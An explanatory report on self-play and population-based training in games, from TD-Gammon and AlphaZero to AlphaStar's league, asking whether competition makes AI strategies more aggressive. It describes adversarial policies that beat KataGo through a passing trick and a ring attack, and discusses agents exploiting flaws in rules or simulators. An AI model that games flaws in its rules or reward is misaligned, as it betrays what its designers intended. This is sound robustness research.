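# Self-play and population-based training: do competing AI systems learn increasingly aggressive strategies?

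## What are self-play and population-based training, and what counts as an aggressive strategy?

Self-play trains an AI system against current or earlier copies of itself. Population-based training trains many systems at once and replaces weak ones with altered copies of strong ones along the way. Both methods belong mainly to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards instead of worked examples. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, credit self-play with strategies beyond human expertise in Go, chess, poker and video games. Some of the resulting programs have also acquired a reputation for reckless or hostile play, which makes it easy to suspect that competition itself makes systems aggressive. Whether it does depends largely on what "aggressive" means, and people who use the word rarely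 define it.

### The basic terms, in one small game

In rock-paper-scissors, the player is called the agent, and the rule it uses to choose an action is its policy. Here the policy is just three probabilities, but in larger games it is usually a neural network that takes the position as input and outputs a move. After each round the agent receives a reward, such as +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. If the opponent plays rock too often, paper wins more often than it loses, and over many rounds the policy shifts towards paper.

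In longer games, the reward comes late. A backgammon player makes dozens of moves before anyone wins, and the learning method has to work out which of them contributed to the result. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) lists this difficulty among the reasons why reinforcement learning had until then had few practical successes. The usual formal goal is a policy that maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one time step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The designers choose what earns reward, so an agent rewarded only for winning gets no extra reward for good sportsmanship.

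In self-play, the second player is a copy of the first. As the agent drifts towards paper, so does its copy, and scissors starts to win more often. Self-play is appealing because the opponent improves exactly as fast as the learner.

Rock-paper-scissors is a zero-sum game because one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. In a general-sum game, both can gain or both can lose. Zhang and colleagues give the example of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects each choose between confessing and lying. If both lie, each serves two years; if both confess, each serves seven; if only one confesses, the confessor serves one year and the liar eight. Their combined time can be four, nine or fourteen years, so one suspect's gain is not always the other's loss.

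A best response is the strategy that scores highest against a given opponent strategy. For example, paper is the best response to someone who always shows rock. In the prisoner's dilemma, confessing is the best response whether the other player confesses or lies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Both players confessing is a Nash equilibrium, although both would be better off if both lied. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for each player to show each hand a third of the time.

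A strategy's exploitability is how much more an opponent built to beat it can gain against it than against equilibrium play. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 points a round. The same opponent would gain nothing on average against equilibrium play, so the strategy's exploitability is 0.25.

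Elo ratings, which come from chess, turn match results into one number per player. The gap between two players' numbers predicts the score between them. On the usual scale, a player 200 points ahead should take about 76% of the points. But a player's rating doesn't show whether some opponent can beat it every time. Suppose one player always shows rock, another always shows paper and a third always shows scissors. After a round-robin, all three have the same Elo rating, yet each loses every round to one of the other two.

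### From Samuel's checkers to TD-Gammon

Self-play is about as old as machine learning. Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, showed that a program could learn to play better checkers than the person who wrote it after 8 or 10 hours of machine play. The program acted as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its way of scoring positions after every move, while Beta kept its own fixed during each game. If Alpha won, Beta adopted Alpha's scoring. After Alpha had lost a few games, usually three, the program made a drastic and arbitrary change to Alpha's scoring to get it unstuck. Three decades later, Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon, a neural network that chose the moves for both sides in backgammon. It began with random play, when a single game could last several thousand moves. After each move, the learning rule shifted the network's earlier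 estimates of who would win towards its newest one, and at the end of the game it used the actual result instead. By 1993 the network had played 1.5 million games against itself, and it lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point.

Tesauro gave part of the credit to the dice, which kept producing new positions. He warned that in a game without chance, a program that plays only itself may explore a narrow part of the game and settle on a very poor strategy that works only there. Researchers had already seen such failures in checkers and Go.

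### Two meanings of "population-based"

One remedy is to train agents against an opponent population. This is a pool of different agents, often all still learning, from which the training procedure draws each agent's opponents. Zhang and colleagues also call this self-play, but it differs importantly from training against copies alone, because an agent that meets only its own copies never has to deal with a style it doesn't have.

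The phrase "population-based training" originally referred to a way of tuning hyperparameters, the settings (such as the size of each learning step) that designers normally fix before training starts. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) describes a method in which many learners train in parallel, starting with different settings. At intervals, each learner is scored on the measure the designers actually want to improve. A learner that is doing badly copies the network and settings of a better one, changes the copied settings at random, and continues training. The paper calls the copying step "exploit", but this does not mean exploiting an opponent. The learners don't have to interact. One of the paper's tests was English-to-German translation, which involves no opponent, so the learners competed only over which of them would be copied.

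Both meanings apply to a system published a year later. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained 30 agents at DeepMind to play Capture the Flag, a video game in which two teams raid each other's bases and can "tag" opponents to put them briefly out of play. The agents served as one another's teammates and opponents, and were matched with others of similar skill using Elo ratings, because agents learn little from one-sided matches. During training, the 2017 tuning method adjusted both the agents' learning rates and their internal rewards, meaning how much each scoreboard event counted as they learned, and kept the versions that won matches.

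If agents in such a system became more aggressive, the cause could be the variety of opponents, or selection could have shifted the rewards towards aggressive play. Only an experiment that switches off one of the two could show which.

The Capture the Flag work also shows how researchers can test for exploitability in a game too large to solve. The agents' Elo rating was well above that of strong human players. In a separate trial, two professional games testers played against one fixed pair of agents, and after twelve hours of practice they won 25% of games and drew 6.3%. This is good evidence that the agents are robust against people, but it doesn't show how well an agent trained specifically to exploit them could do. The trial also doesn't test whether training against a varied pool keeps strategies improving where self-play alone would cycle through them.

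### Four things "aggressive" can mean

People call a strategy aggressive for at least four reasons, and a strategy may fit one of them and none of the others.

The mildest kind of aggressive strategy is high-risk attack, which gives up safety for the chance of a quick gain. In backgammon, for some thirty years, nearly all experts answered an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by "slotting", which leaves a checker exposed to a high chance of a hit but builds a threatening position if the opponent misses. TD-Gammon, the stronger player in this case, preferred the less risky move of splitting its two rearmost checkers. Evidence for the split came from a rollout, in which a computer plays each candidate position to the end thousands of times with different dice and compares the average results. Players tried the split and won with it, and by 1995, Tesauro reports, slotting had virtually disappeared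 from tournaments (it later made a partial comeback for the 2-1 roll). Rollouts can also measure risk, because they show how widely the results vary and how often the gamble fails.

The claim that a system harms others more than winning requires is more serious and harder to establish. In Capture the Flag, tagging an opponent who is running off with the flag helps the team win, but hunting down an opponent far from either flag in a match already decided does not. One could measure the excess harm by finding a second policy that wins just as often but does less damage, and taking the difference in damage. But one would first need to check whether the reward favors the extra damage. In backgammon, a "gammon", a win before the loser has taken a single checker off the board, counts double, so a program that keeps hitting a beaten opponent may be playing for the extra points.

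A strategy can also breach norms, the things participants expect of one another whether or not the rules enforce them. The Capture the Flag agents learned to wait inside the opponents' base for a flag to reappear. Human players do this too, and in many shooting games other players disapprove of it. Jaderberg and colleagues did not set out to measure norm-breaking, but their method would suit it. They used an algorithm to sort short stretches of play into recurring behaviours, and compared how often some of these occurred per game among agents and among humans. Researchers could do the same for breaches of a norm, provided somebody wrote the norm down before looking at the results. They would need the human rate because a count of the agents' breaches means little without it.

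Agents can also win by exploiting flaws in the rules or the simulator. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors program accepts moves a fraction of a second late. An agent could learn to wait, see its opponent's move, and win every round. If researchers fix the flaw and let the same agent play again, the drop in its win rate shows how much it relied on the flaw. They can also train a new agent in the flawed game against an opponent that never learns, because agents exploit badly specified rewards even without competition. If the new agent finds the same trick, an arms race is not needed to explain it.

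### Strength, and the words of observers

A strategy can be stronger without showing any of these features. The Capture the Flag agents reacted to a newly visible opponent in 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for humans, and hit with 80% of their tags, compared with 48% for humans. These are differences in speed and aim, though a human opponent might call the play merciless. When the researchers reduced the agents' accuracy to roughly the human level, without retraining, the agents still won more often than the humans did. Defence of the home base was among the behaviours most prominent late in training, so improvement did not mean ever more attacking.

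Many reports of aggressive AI play, including much of what commentators wrote about the Go program AlphaGo, rest on expert descriptions. Kit Woolsey, one of the leading backgammon analysts of the 1990s, told Tesauro that his backgammon program's judgement on "bold vs. safe play decisions" was phenomenal. Woolsey was praising the program's ability to judge when to be bold, but his remark could easily be misread as a claim that it played boldly. Tesauro conceded that an expert's assessment is at least partly subjective, and regarded rollouts as the unbiased measure. Experts do notice things that nobody thought to count, but their testimony can hardly establish a trend over the course of training unless the same observer has looked at early and late versions without knowing which was which.

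### The claim in three steps

The suspicion that competitive training breeds aggression combines three claims, and each can fail on its own.

1. Competition creates an arms race, in which each side's improvement forces a new one from the other. Among learning agents this produces an autocurriculum, a sequence of harder and harder tasks that the agents set for one another and that nobody designed. The step fails if learning stalls, or if the players merely chase each other from rock to paper to scissors and back.
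2. The arms race makes strategies more aggressive. At least one of the four features would have to grow as training goes on, and to grow more than it does in agents that learn without adapting rivals. Rising Elo ratings are no evidence for this step.
3. The effect extends to security tasks, where AI systems attack and defend language models, software and networks. An attacker in such a task is there to attack, so a rising success rate is only growing skill. Evidence of growing aggression would be something more specific, such as damage to systems that were never the target, or attacks that break the conditions of the exercise.

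## How does AlphaGo-style self-play make a player stronger, and does it make play more aggressive?

Go and chess are good tests of the first two steps of this claim because their rules are fixed and the company DeepMind has published a good deal about how its programs' play changed as they trained. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board than the other. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. There are about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so no program can search them all, and a strong one must evaluate new positions well.

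### From human games to none

DeepMind's first strong Go program, AlphaGo, learned from human games before it learned from self-play. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, first trained a policy network to predict the human player's next move, using 30 million positions from games that people had played on an online server. The network predicted 57% of moves correctly on positions held back for testing. It then played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, and the learning rule made its moves from won games more likely and its moves from lost games less likely. The researchers used a pool of past versions to prevent overfitting, where the network learns tricks that work only against its newest copy. After self-play, the network won more than 80% of its games against the version that had only imitated people.

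A separate value network learned to estimate who would win from a given position. When the researchers trained it on complete human games, it memorised them, because successive positions differ by only one stone but share the same result. They avoided this by training the network on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game.

During a match, AlphaGo combined these networks with a search through possible continuations. It won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs and, in October 2015, all five games of a formal match against the European champion, Fan Hui. A later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. The search worked better with move suggestions from the network that imitated people, even though the self-play network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suspected that this was because people consider a varied set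 of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the best one. If so, self-play can narrow a player's range of moves even while it improves the player's results.

### The training loop

AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, used no human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues started with the rules of the game and a single network with random settings, then repeated four steps.

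1. For the current position, the network outputs a probability p for each move and a value v. The value estimates the final result on a scale from −1 (the player to move loses) to +1 (the player to move wins).
2. A tree search uses these outputs to examine likely continuations, and produces a better set of move probabilities, π.
3. The program picks a move according to π and does the same for the other side, until the game ends. The result z is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
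4. Training adjusts the network so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z.

The improvement comes from the search. For each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation follows a path through a tree of possible continuations, choosing the move with the highest Q + U at each position. Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. U is a bonus proportional to P√(ΣN)/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of simulations that have already tried it, and ΣN is the total for all moves in that position. The search therefore starts with the moves the network rates most probable and shifts towards those with high average values. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search adds that value to the averages of all the moves that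 led there. After the last simulation, the number of simulations that tried each move determines π.

The fully trained network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. The move probabilities produced by search (π) can therefore be much better than the network's own (p), so it makes sense to train the network to imitate the search. Once the network has improved, it gives the search better suggestions to start from, and the next round of games is stronger.

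A new version of the network replaced the current best one in generating self-play games only if it won more than 55% of 400 test games against it. To keep the games varied, the program chose the first 30 moves of each game partly at random and added noise to the network's suggestions throughout.

### The loss function

Training reduces one number, the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from their targets:

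l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result, so surprising results produce larger corrections. Suppose v is 0.2, meaning a 60% chance of winning. The error is then (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 if the player wins and (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44 if it loses.

The second term measures how badly the network's move probabilities match those of the search. In a position with three moves, the network might give them probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, while the search gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The term is then −(0.7 ln 0.4 + 0.2 ln 0.4 + 0.1 ln 0.2), or about 0.99. It would fall to its minimum, about 0.80, if the network's probabilities equaled those of the search.

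The third term adds up the squares of all the adjustable numbers in the network, written θ, and multiplies the sum by a small constant c, which was 0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero. This discourages extreme values, which tend to fit the training games too closely.

The loss has no term for captures, attacks or the margin of victory. If a program trained this way plays aggressively, it must be because aggressive moves did well in the search and led to wins.

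### Games, training time and results

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) extended the method to other games and called the result AlphaZero. They trained separate copies for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, each starting from random play. Since chess and shogi allow draws, AlphaZero estimates the expected result, with a draw counting as 0. It also drops the 55% test, so the newest network always plays the training games.

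| Program | Self-play games | Training time | Match result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 4.9 million | 3 days | 100–0 against the AlphaGo version that beat Lee Sedol |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 29 million | 40 days | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses against Stockfish |
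| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses against Elmo |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 60–40 against the three-day AlphaGo Zero |

AlphaZero trained quickly in large part because 5,000 specialised processors generated its games. Tord Romstad, one of the developers of the chess program Stockfish, objected that the fixed minute per move and the small memory allowance had handicapped his program. Silver, Hubert and colleagues largely answer him in the final version of the paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, which reports a match of 1,000 games with three hours per game and an extra 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

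AlphaGo Zero's rating rose smoothly throughout training, without the oscillations that earlier research had led people to expect. The program seems to have become stronger, at least against other versions of itself, rather than cycling through strategies that beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors.

### Why an equal opponent teaches most

If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and p now stands for the player's chance of winning, the average result is p. A win is 1 − p above this average and has probability p, while a loss is p below it and has probability 1 − p. The variance is the average squared distance from the average result, so it equals p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

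Against an equal opponent, the player's chance of winning, p, is 0.5 and the variance of the result is 0.25. If the player wins 95% of its games, or loses 95% of them, the variance is 0.0475, less than a fifth as much. A learner that judges moves by results needs this variation, because if nearly every game ends in a win, good and bad moves get nearly the same credit. Self-play keeps p near 0.5 without anyone adjusting the difficulty. Jaderberg and colleagues matched their Capture the Flag agents by skill for much the same reason.

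However, this calculation only measures how much the results vary, which may have nothing to do with the player's worst weaknesses. Two copies with the same blind spot split their games evenly even if it never comes up. The calculation also fits the original AlphaGo's self-play stage better than it fits AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, because their search supplies a training target for every position, whoever wins.

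### What the reward implies about risk

AlphaGo Zero maximises its probability of winning, and a win by half a point counts as much as a win by fifty. If a quiet move wins by half a point 99% of the time and a sharp move wins by twenty points 95% of the time, it should play the quiet move. A program that is ahead should therefore give up points when doing so makes the win safer. In terms of the four features of aggression, nothing rewards it for harming the opponent more than is necessary to win.

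A program that maximises its chance of winning has reason to gamble when it is behind. If sound play wins 2% of the time and a reckless invasion wins 5%, the invasion is the better move, because the margin of defeat doesn't matter. A single game may therefore contain both timid and reckless moves, and an observer who saw only one kind could easily misjudge the effect of training. In AlphaGo's match against Fan Hui, only one game went to a final count, and AlphaGo won it by 2.5 points. That narrow margin is consistent with safe play but could have other causes.

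The designers also choose how much a draw is worth. AlphaZero scores a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, so a certain draw is worth exactly as much as an even chance of winning or losing. Under football's system of three points for a win, one for a draw and none for a loss, the even gamble would be worth 1.5 points and the draw only 1. I expect a program trained that way would take more risks, although the method of self-play would be identical.

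### Sacrifices, draws and solid openings

The usual evidence that self-play makes play more aggressive is AlphaZero's chess. Grandmaster Jon Ludvig Hammer called it "insane attacking chess". Matthew Sadler, who analysed the games for DeepMind, and Natasha Regan wrote a book about them, *Game Changer* (2019). Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero sacrificed pieces in several games for long-term advantage.

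In one of the ten sample games from the 2017 match, for example, AlphaZero was playing White and was already a pawn down when Stockfish attacked one of its knights at move 18. AlphaZero left the knight where it was and brought a rook into play. Stockfish took the knight with its king, which ended up exposed at the edge of the board. Twenty moves later, after a long series of exchanges, AlphaZero had a rook against a knight, a clear advantage.

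These sacrifices hardly count as high-risk attack, because they paid off slowly and AlphaZero rarely lost. In the 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it drew 839 games, lost 6 and scored 57.45% of the points. A player who never drew would have needed about 575 wins and 425 losses for the same score. AlphaZero lost so rarely partly because it was stronger than Stockfish, and a stronger opponent might have refuted some of the sacrifices. Rollouts of both the sacrifice and the best quiet alternative, as in backgammon, could settle whether the sacrifices were sound.

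The sample games are also a biased selection, since all ten are wins from a match in which 72 of the 100 games were draws. Even so, they include a good deal of patient play. One lasted 117 moves, and in both games where AlphaZero had Black, it chose the Berlin Defence, an opening grandmasters value for its solidity.

### How the style changed during training

Showing that aggression grew requires comparing early and late versions of a program, so a finished program's sacrifices are not enough. AlphaGo Zero's developers published three of its self-play games from different stages of training. After 3 hours, the program focused greedily on capturing stones, much as a human beginner does. After 19 hours, its play showed a grasp of territory and of which groups could survive. The game at 70 hours involved several battles across the board, and White won by half a point. By this description, the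 crudest attacking came first and faded as skill grew. But the evidence is only three games, described by the program's developers, who knew which version played each one.

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) tracks how the program's opening play changed during training. For the first 25,000 training steps, the program favoured all opening moves roughly equally. It learned the basic values of the pieces between about 10,000 and 30,000 steps, and developed recognisable opening theory between 25,000 and 60,000. Advancing the king's pawn two squares, a popular first move, went from unremarkable to fully established within 10,000 steps, or about 1% of the training time. Slow refinement followed over hundreds of thousands of steps.

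The rapid discovery of standard openings, followed by small corrections, looks more like convergence on good play than escalating aggression. If each side had kept forcing the other into bolder openings, we would expect a long drift towards sharper lines. Openings are only a rough guide to style, though, since a program could open conventionally and still take more risks later in the game.

A better test of whether self-play makes play more aggressive would compare it with training that involves no adapting opponent. Silver and colleagues trained two programs suited to this comparison, AlphaGo Zero and a network of the same design that learned to predict the moves in human games. The second network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. The researchers concluded that self-play may have led to a qualitatively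 different strategy. That strategy need not be more aggressive, but counting sacrifices or measuring the spread of results in both programs' games could show whether it is.

### A weak player that beats KataGo

Go offers a clear example of a program winning by what looks like a trick, but ordinary self-play didn't produce it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by AlphaZero-style self-play. They froze KataGo and trained a new agent, the adversary, solely to beat it. During training, the adversary could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its internal settings.

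The researchers trained the adversary using AlphaZero's method, with two main changes. The adversary played against KataGo instead of a copy of itself, and learned only from its own moves. Its search also used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, because a search that assumed both players choose moves the same way would have predicted them badly. The adversary started from random play, so the researchers trained it first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as it improved.

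Adam Gleave and colleagues had introduced this kind of attack in 2020 against agents that controlled simulated robots. Those agents played below human level, and an adversary could often win just by causing small changes in their movements. It was unclear whether a superhuman player would be vulnerable too.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It secured a small corner and scattered stones through the much larger area that KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed, the adversary also passed, and the game ended. Human players would normally agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them. The formal computer rules KataGo had trained under leave them on the board, so KataGo got no points for the area around them.

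Of the four features of aggression, this most resembles exploiting a flaw in the rules, although the rules worked as written and KataGo made the mistake. It doesn't support the idea of an arms race, because KataGo never adapted to the adversary. The adversary learned from a reward for winning against frozen versions of KataGo, which the researchers replaced with stronger ones on a schedule.

The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while the result was still open, and trained a second adversary. This one tricks KataGo into losing a large, ring-shaped group of stones. Without search, KataGo lost all 1,048 games. With 4,096 search simulations per move, which should make it much stronger than the best humans, it lost 95.7% of games. An unmodified KataGo still lost 72% of games with ten million simulations per move. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used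 to train KataGo.

Yet the adversary is a poor Go player. It beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to ordinary club players. Some researchers had argued that such loops become rare in games like Go as players get stronger, so that ratings would be more informative among the strongest players, but this loop includes a player far above human level. Human experts have also learned the ring attack and used it, without a computer's help, to beat several superhuman programs.

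Like KataGo, a replica of AlphaZero was also vulnerable to attack. Wang and colleagues cite concurrent work by Timbers and colleagues, whose attack won 90% of games against the replica when it played without search and 65% when it used 800 simulations per move.

### Why the defences failed

A beginner can learn to defend against the ring attack, so the weakness should be easy to fix. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses.

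KataGo's developer had already tried one of them. Since December 2022, a small share of KataGo's self-play games, at first 0.08%, had started from positions typical of the attack. The retrained KataGo dealt well with the original adversary. But Tseng and colleagues trained a new one that won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo used 65,536 simulations per move. The new attack used a larger and more elongated ring. Another adversary exploited a different weakness, getting the December 2023 version to give away two stones for no reason in a position where a rule against repeating the board then prevented the recapture. This adversary won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 simulations per move, but did less well against deeper search.

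The second defence was an arms race of nine rounds. In each round, the researchers trained the defender against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved defender. The defender played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself. The final defender beat all the earlier adversaries, but the ninth adversary still won 42% of games against it at 65,536 simulations. A separately trained adversary, which had never played the intermediate defenders, won 81% of games at 512 simulations. Training it took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender.

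For the third defence, the researchers replaced KataGo's usual type of neural network with a vision transformer, which has different built-in assumptions about images. The new program reached professional level but had the same weakness. The original network design is therefore unlikely to be the cause, and Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself. A player that only faces opponents with its own strength and way of reasoning may learn a way of judging whether groups are safe that works almost everywhere but fails on rings. More search reduces the weakness but doesn't remove it, presumably because the search relies on the same network to judge the positions it reaches.

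The nine-round experiment is also a small test of whether an arms race makes strategies more extreme. Both sides improved, since later adversaries generally beat earlier defenders and later defenders beat earlier adversaries. But the attacks hardly changed in kind and did not become more extreme. All the adversaries went after a ring-shaped group, and they differed mainly in the ring's size and location and the stones inside it. The ninth preferred a small, minimal group inside the ring.

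### Why self-play strength doesn't limit the worst case

In a symmetric zero-sum game, any policy scores zero on average against a copy of itself, so that score doesn't show how exploitable the policy is. Even a rock-paper-scissors player that always plays rock ties every round against itself. Testing against earlier versions helps somewhat, but they come from the same training and may well share the same faults.

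Rare positions make the problem worse. Suppose a player always loses once a certain kind of position appears, and such positions appear in one self-play game out of 10,000. Fixing the fault would raise the player's win rate by at most 0.01 percentage points, and a 400-game test like AlphaGo Zero's could not detect so small a change. But an adversary that steers towards these positions could beat the player in nearly every game. If both copies in self-play misjudge the positions in the same way, neither is likely to steer towards them, so the positions may not come up often enough in training to correct the fault.

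Idealised forms of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit. But the classic result assumes that the learner can find an exact best response to everything its opponents have done so far. AlphaGo Zero learned only from its most recent 500,000 games, and its search only approximated a best response to a copy of itself. One remedy is to add opponents that don't share the player's habits, including exploiters, which are trained only to find weaknesses in other agents.

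## Why train against a population, and when does it keep strategies advancing?

Researchers train agents against a population because a learner that plays only against itself can keep winning without improving. Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example of how this happens, and it also shows why a larger pool of opponents helps only if the learner responds to it in the right way.

### Winning every comparison

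Suppose a learner playing rock-paper-scissors always adopts the best response to its previous version. Version 1 always plays rock, so version 2 plays paper, version 3 scissors and version 4 rock again. Each version beats the previous one in every round, so each would have passed AlphaGo Zero's entry test, which required a score above 55% against the current best network. Ratings calculated only from games between neighbouring versions would keep rising forever, even though the strategies repeat.

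The learner's exploitability stays at its maximum of one point a round, because an opponent who knows which hand is coming can always beat it. The learner also loses skills it once had. Version 4 loses to paper, which version 3 beat. DeepMind's October 2019 post *AlphaStar*, about its program for the video game StarCraft II, uses the same example and calls this problem forgetting.

In a large game, a learner may take a long time to cycle through its strategies, and each change looks like a discovery. Someone who saw only the change from a cautious strategy to a bold one could easily conclude that competition was making the learner aggressive.

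### Responding to the whole record

In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, the learner responds to the average of its opponents' play so far, instead of only to their latest version.

Suppose the record begins with one rock. Paper is the best response, so the record becomes one rock and one paper. Paper is still best against that record because it beats the rock and ties the paper. After one rock and two papers, paper and scissors do equally well, and the learner switches to scissors. If it switches at every such tie, the record develops as follows.

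| Rounds so far | Rock, paper, scissors shown | Best response to the record | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | paper | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 0 | paper or scissors | 0.33 |
| 6 | 1, 2, 3 | rock or scissors | 0.17 |
| 10 | 4, 3, 3 | paper | 0.10 |
| 100 | 34, 33, 33 | paper | 0.01 |

The record approaches one third each, which is the equilibrium. Other ways of breaking ties lead to the same place, though some take longer.

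Only the average improves, however. The learner's next hand is still a fixed choice, and an opponent who knew it would win the round. To benefit from fictitious play, the learner has to keep the whole record and choose from it at random. In a game that needs neural networks, this means storing old networks and picking one for each match. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues note in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that the mixture converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. Fictitious play also converges in games where all players receive the same payoff, but convergence isn't guaranteed for general-sum games as a whole.

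### Choosing which opponents to respond to

Fictitious play gives every past opponent equal weight, however weak it was. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, turned the weights into something designers can choose. Their algorithm, policy-space response oracles, starts with a single policy that acts at random and repeats four steps. (An oracle here is any procedure that returns a best response.)

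1. Play the policies in the pool against one another and record the average results in a table.
2. Use the table to calculate a meta-strategy, which gives each policy in the pool a probability.
3. Freeze the pool, and train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents picked with those probabilities.
4. Add the new policy to the pool.

Freezing the pool makes step 3 an ordinary learning problem, because the opponents don't change while the new policy trains. The probabilities assigned in step 2 determine which learning method results. Giving all the probability to the newest policy produces the cycle from rock to paper to scissors. Giving every policy in the pool equal probability produces fictitious play.

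A third option is to use the Nash equilibrium of the table, which gives an older algorithm called double oracle. In rock-paper-scissors, if the pool contains only rock, the algorithm adds paper. The equilibrium of a pool with rock and paper is to play paper every time, so it adds scissors next. With all three in the pool, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and no new policy can gain anything against it. Double oracle reaches this equilibrium with three policies, whereas fictitious play needed a hundred rounds to come close. But Lanctot and colleagues point out that in the worst case double oracle has to add every strategy in the game. Rock-paper-scissors is such a case, and double oracle is quick there only because the game has just three strategies.

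A policy trained against an equilibrium may also do badly against opponents the equilibrium leaves out, so Lanctot and colleagues gave every policy in the pool a minimum probability.

They tested the approach in a simple game of laser tag for two agents. On one map, two policies that had trained together scored a combined 30.44 points a game. When the researchers paired policies from separate runs of the same experiment, the total fell 34%, to 20.03. On the map with the largest loss, it fell 72%, from 20.15 to 5.71. The policies had adapted to their particular training partners. With a parallel version of the new algorithm, the losses on these two maps were 5.5% and 15%.

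The results in Leduc poker, a six-card game, were less clear. Response oracles reduced exploitability faster at first than a neural-network version of fictitious play, but then levelled off and ended up more exploitable. They did win more from weak, fixed opponents, though. Training against a population can therefore teach an agent to win more from weak opponents without making it harder for strong ones to exploit.

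### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II poses the same problem on a far larger scale. Two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and fight in real time, and each sees only part of what the other is doing. A player can "rush" by spending on an early attack instead of on the economy. In this report's terms, a rush is a high-risk attack, because it can finish an unprepared opponent within minutes but leaves the attacker poorer if it fails.

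AlphaStar's agents first learned to imitate human players using 971,000 recorded games. They then trained in a league, because DeepMind had found that even fictitious play didn't produce strong agents. One reason was that an agent beats many of its predecessors almost every time and learns little from playing them again.

Vinyals and colleagues trained twelve agents at once, divided among the game's three races. The agents regularly added frozen copies of themselves to the league, which grew to almost 900 players over 44 days. The agents were of three kinds, which differed mainly in which opponents they faced.

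| Agent | Number | Opponents | When a frozen copy joins | Reset to the imitation policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | 35% current main agents, 50% all past players, 15% past main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters | at regular intervals | never |
| Main exploiter | 3 | current main agents, or earlier versions when it is losing badly | after beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after a time limit | every time a copy joins |
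| League exploiter | 6 | all past players | after beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after a time limit | 25% of the time a copy joins |

When an agent plays past members of the league, a rule called prioritised fictitious self-play picks its opponents. If the agent beats an opponent with probability x, that opponent gets the weight (1 − x)^p, and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. p sets how strongly the rule favours difficult opponents. With p = 2 and win rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.81, so the agent meets these opponents about 1%, 23% and 76% of the time.

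Under this rule, a rare strategy that beats the agent keeps coming back until the agent learns to handle it. With equal weights, the agent could mostly ignore that strategy and still have a high average score.

An agent that loses nearly every game also learns little, so struggling agents use the weight x(1 − x) instead, which is highest for opponents of about equal strength. This weight gives the same three opponents shares of 21%, 58% and 21%.

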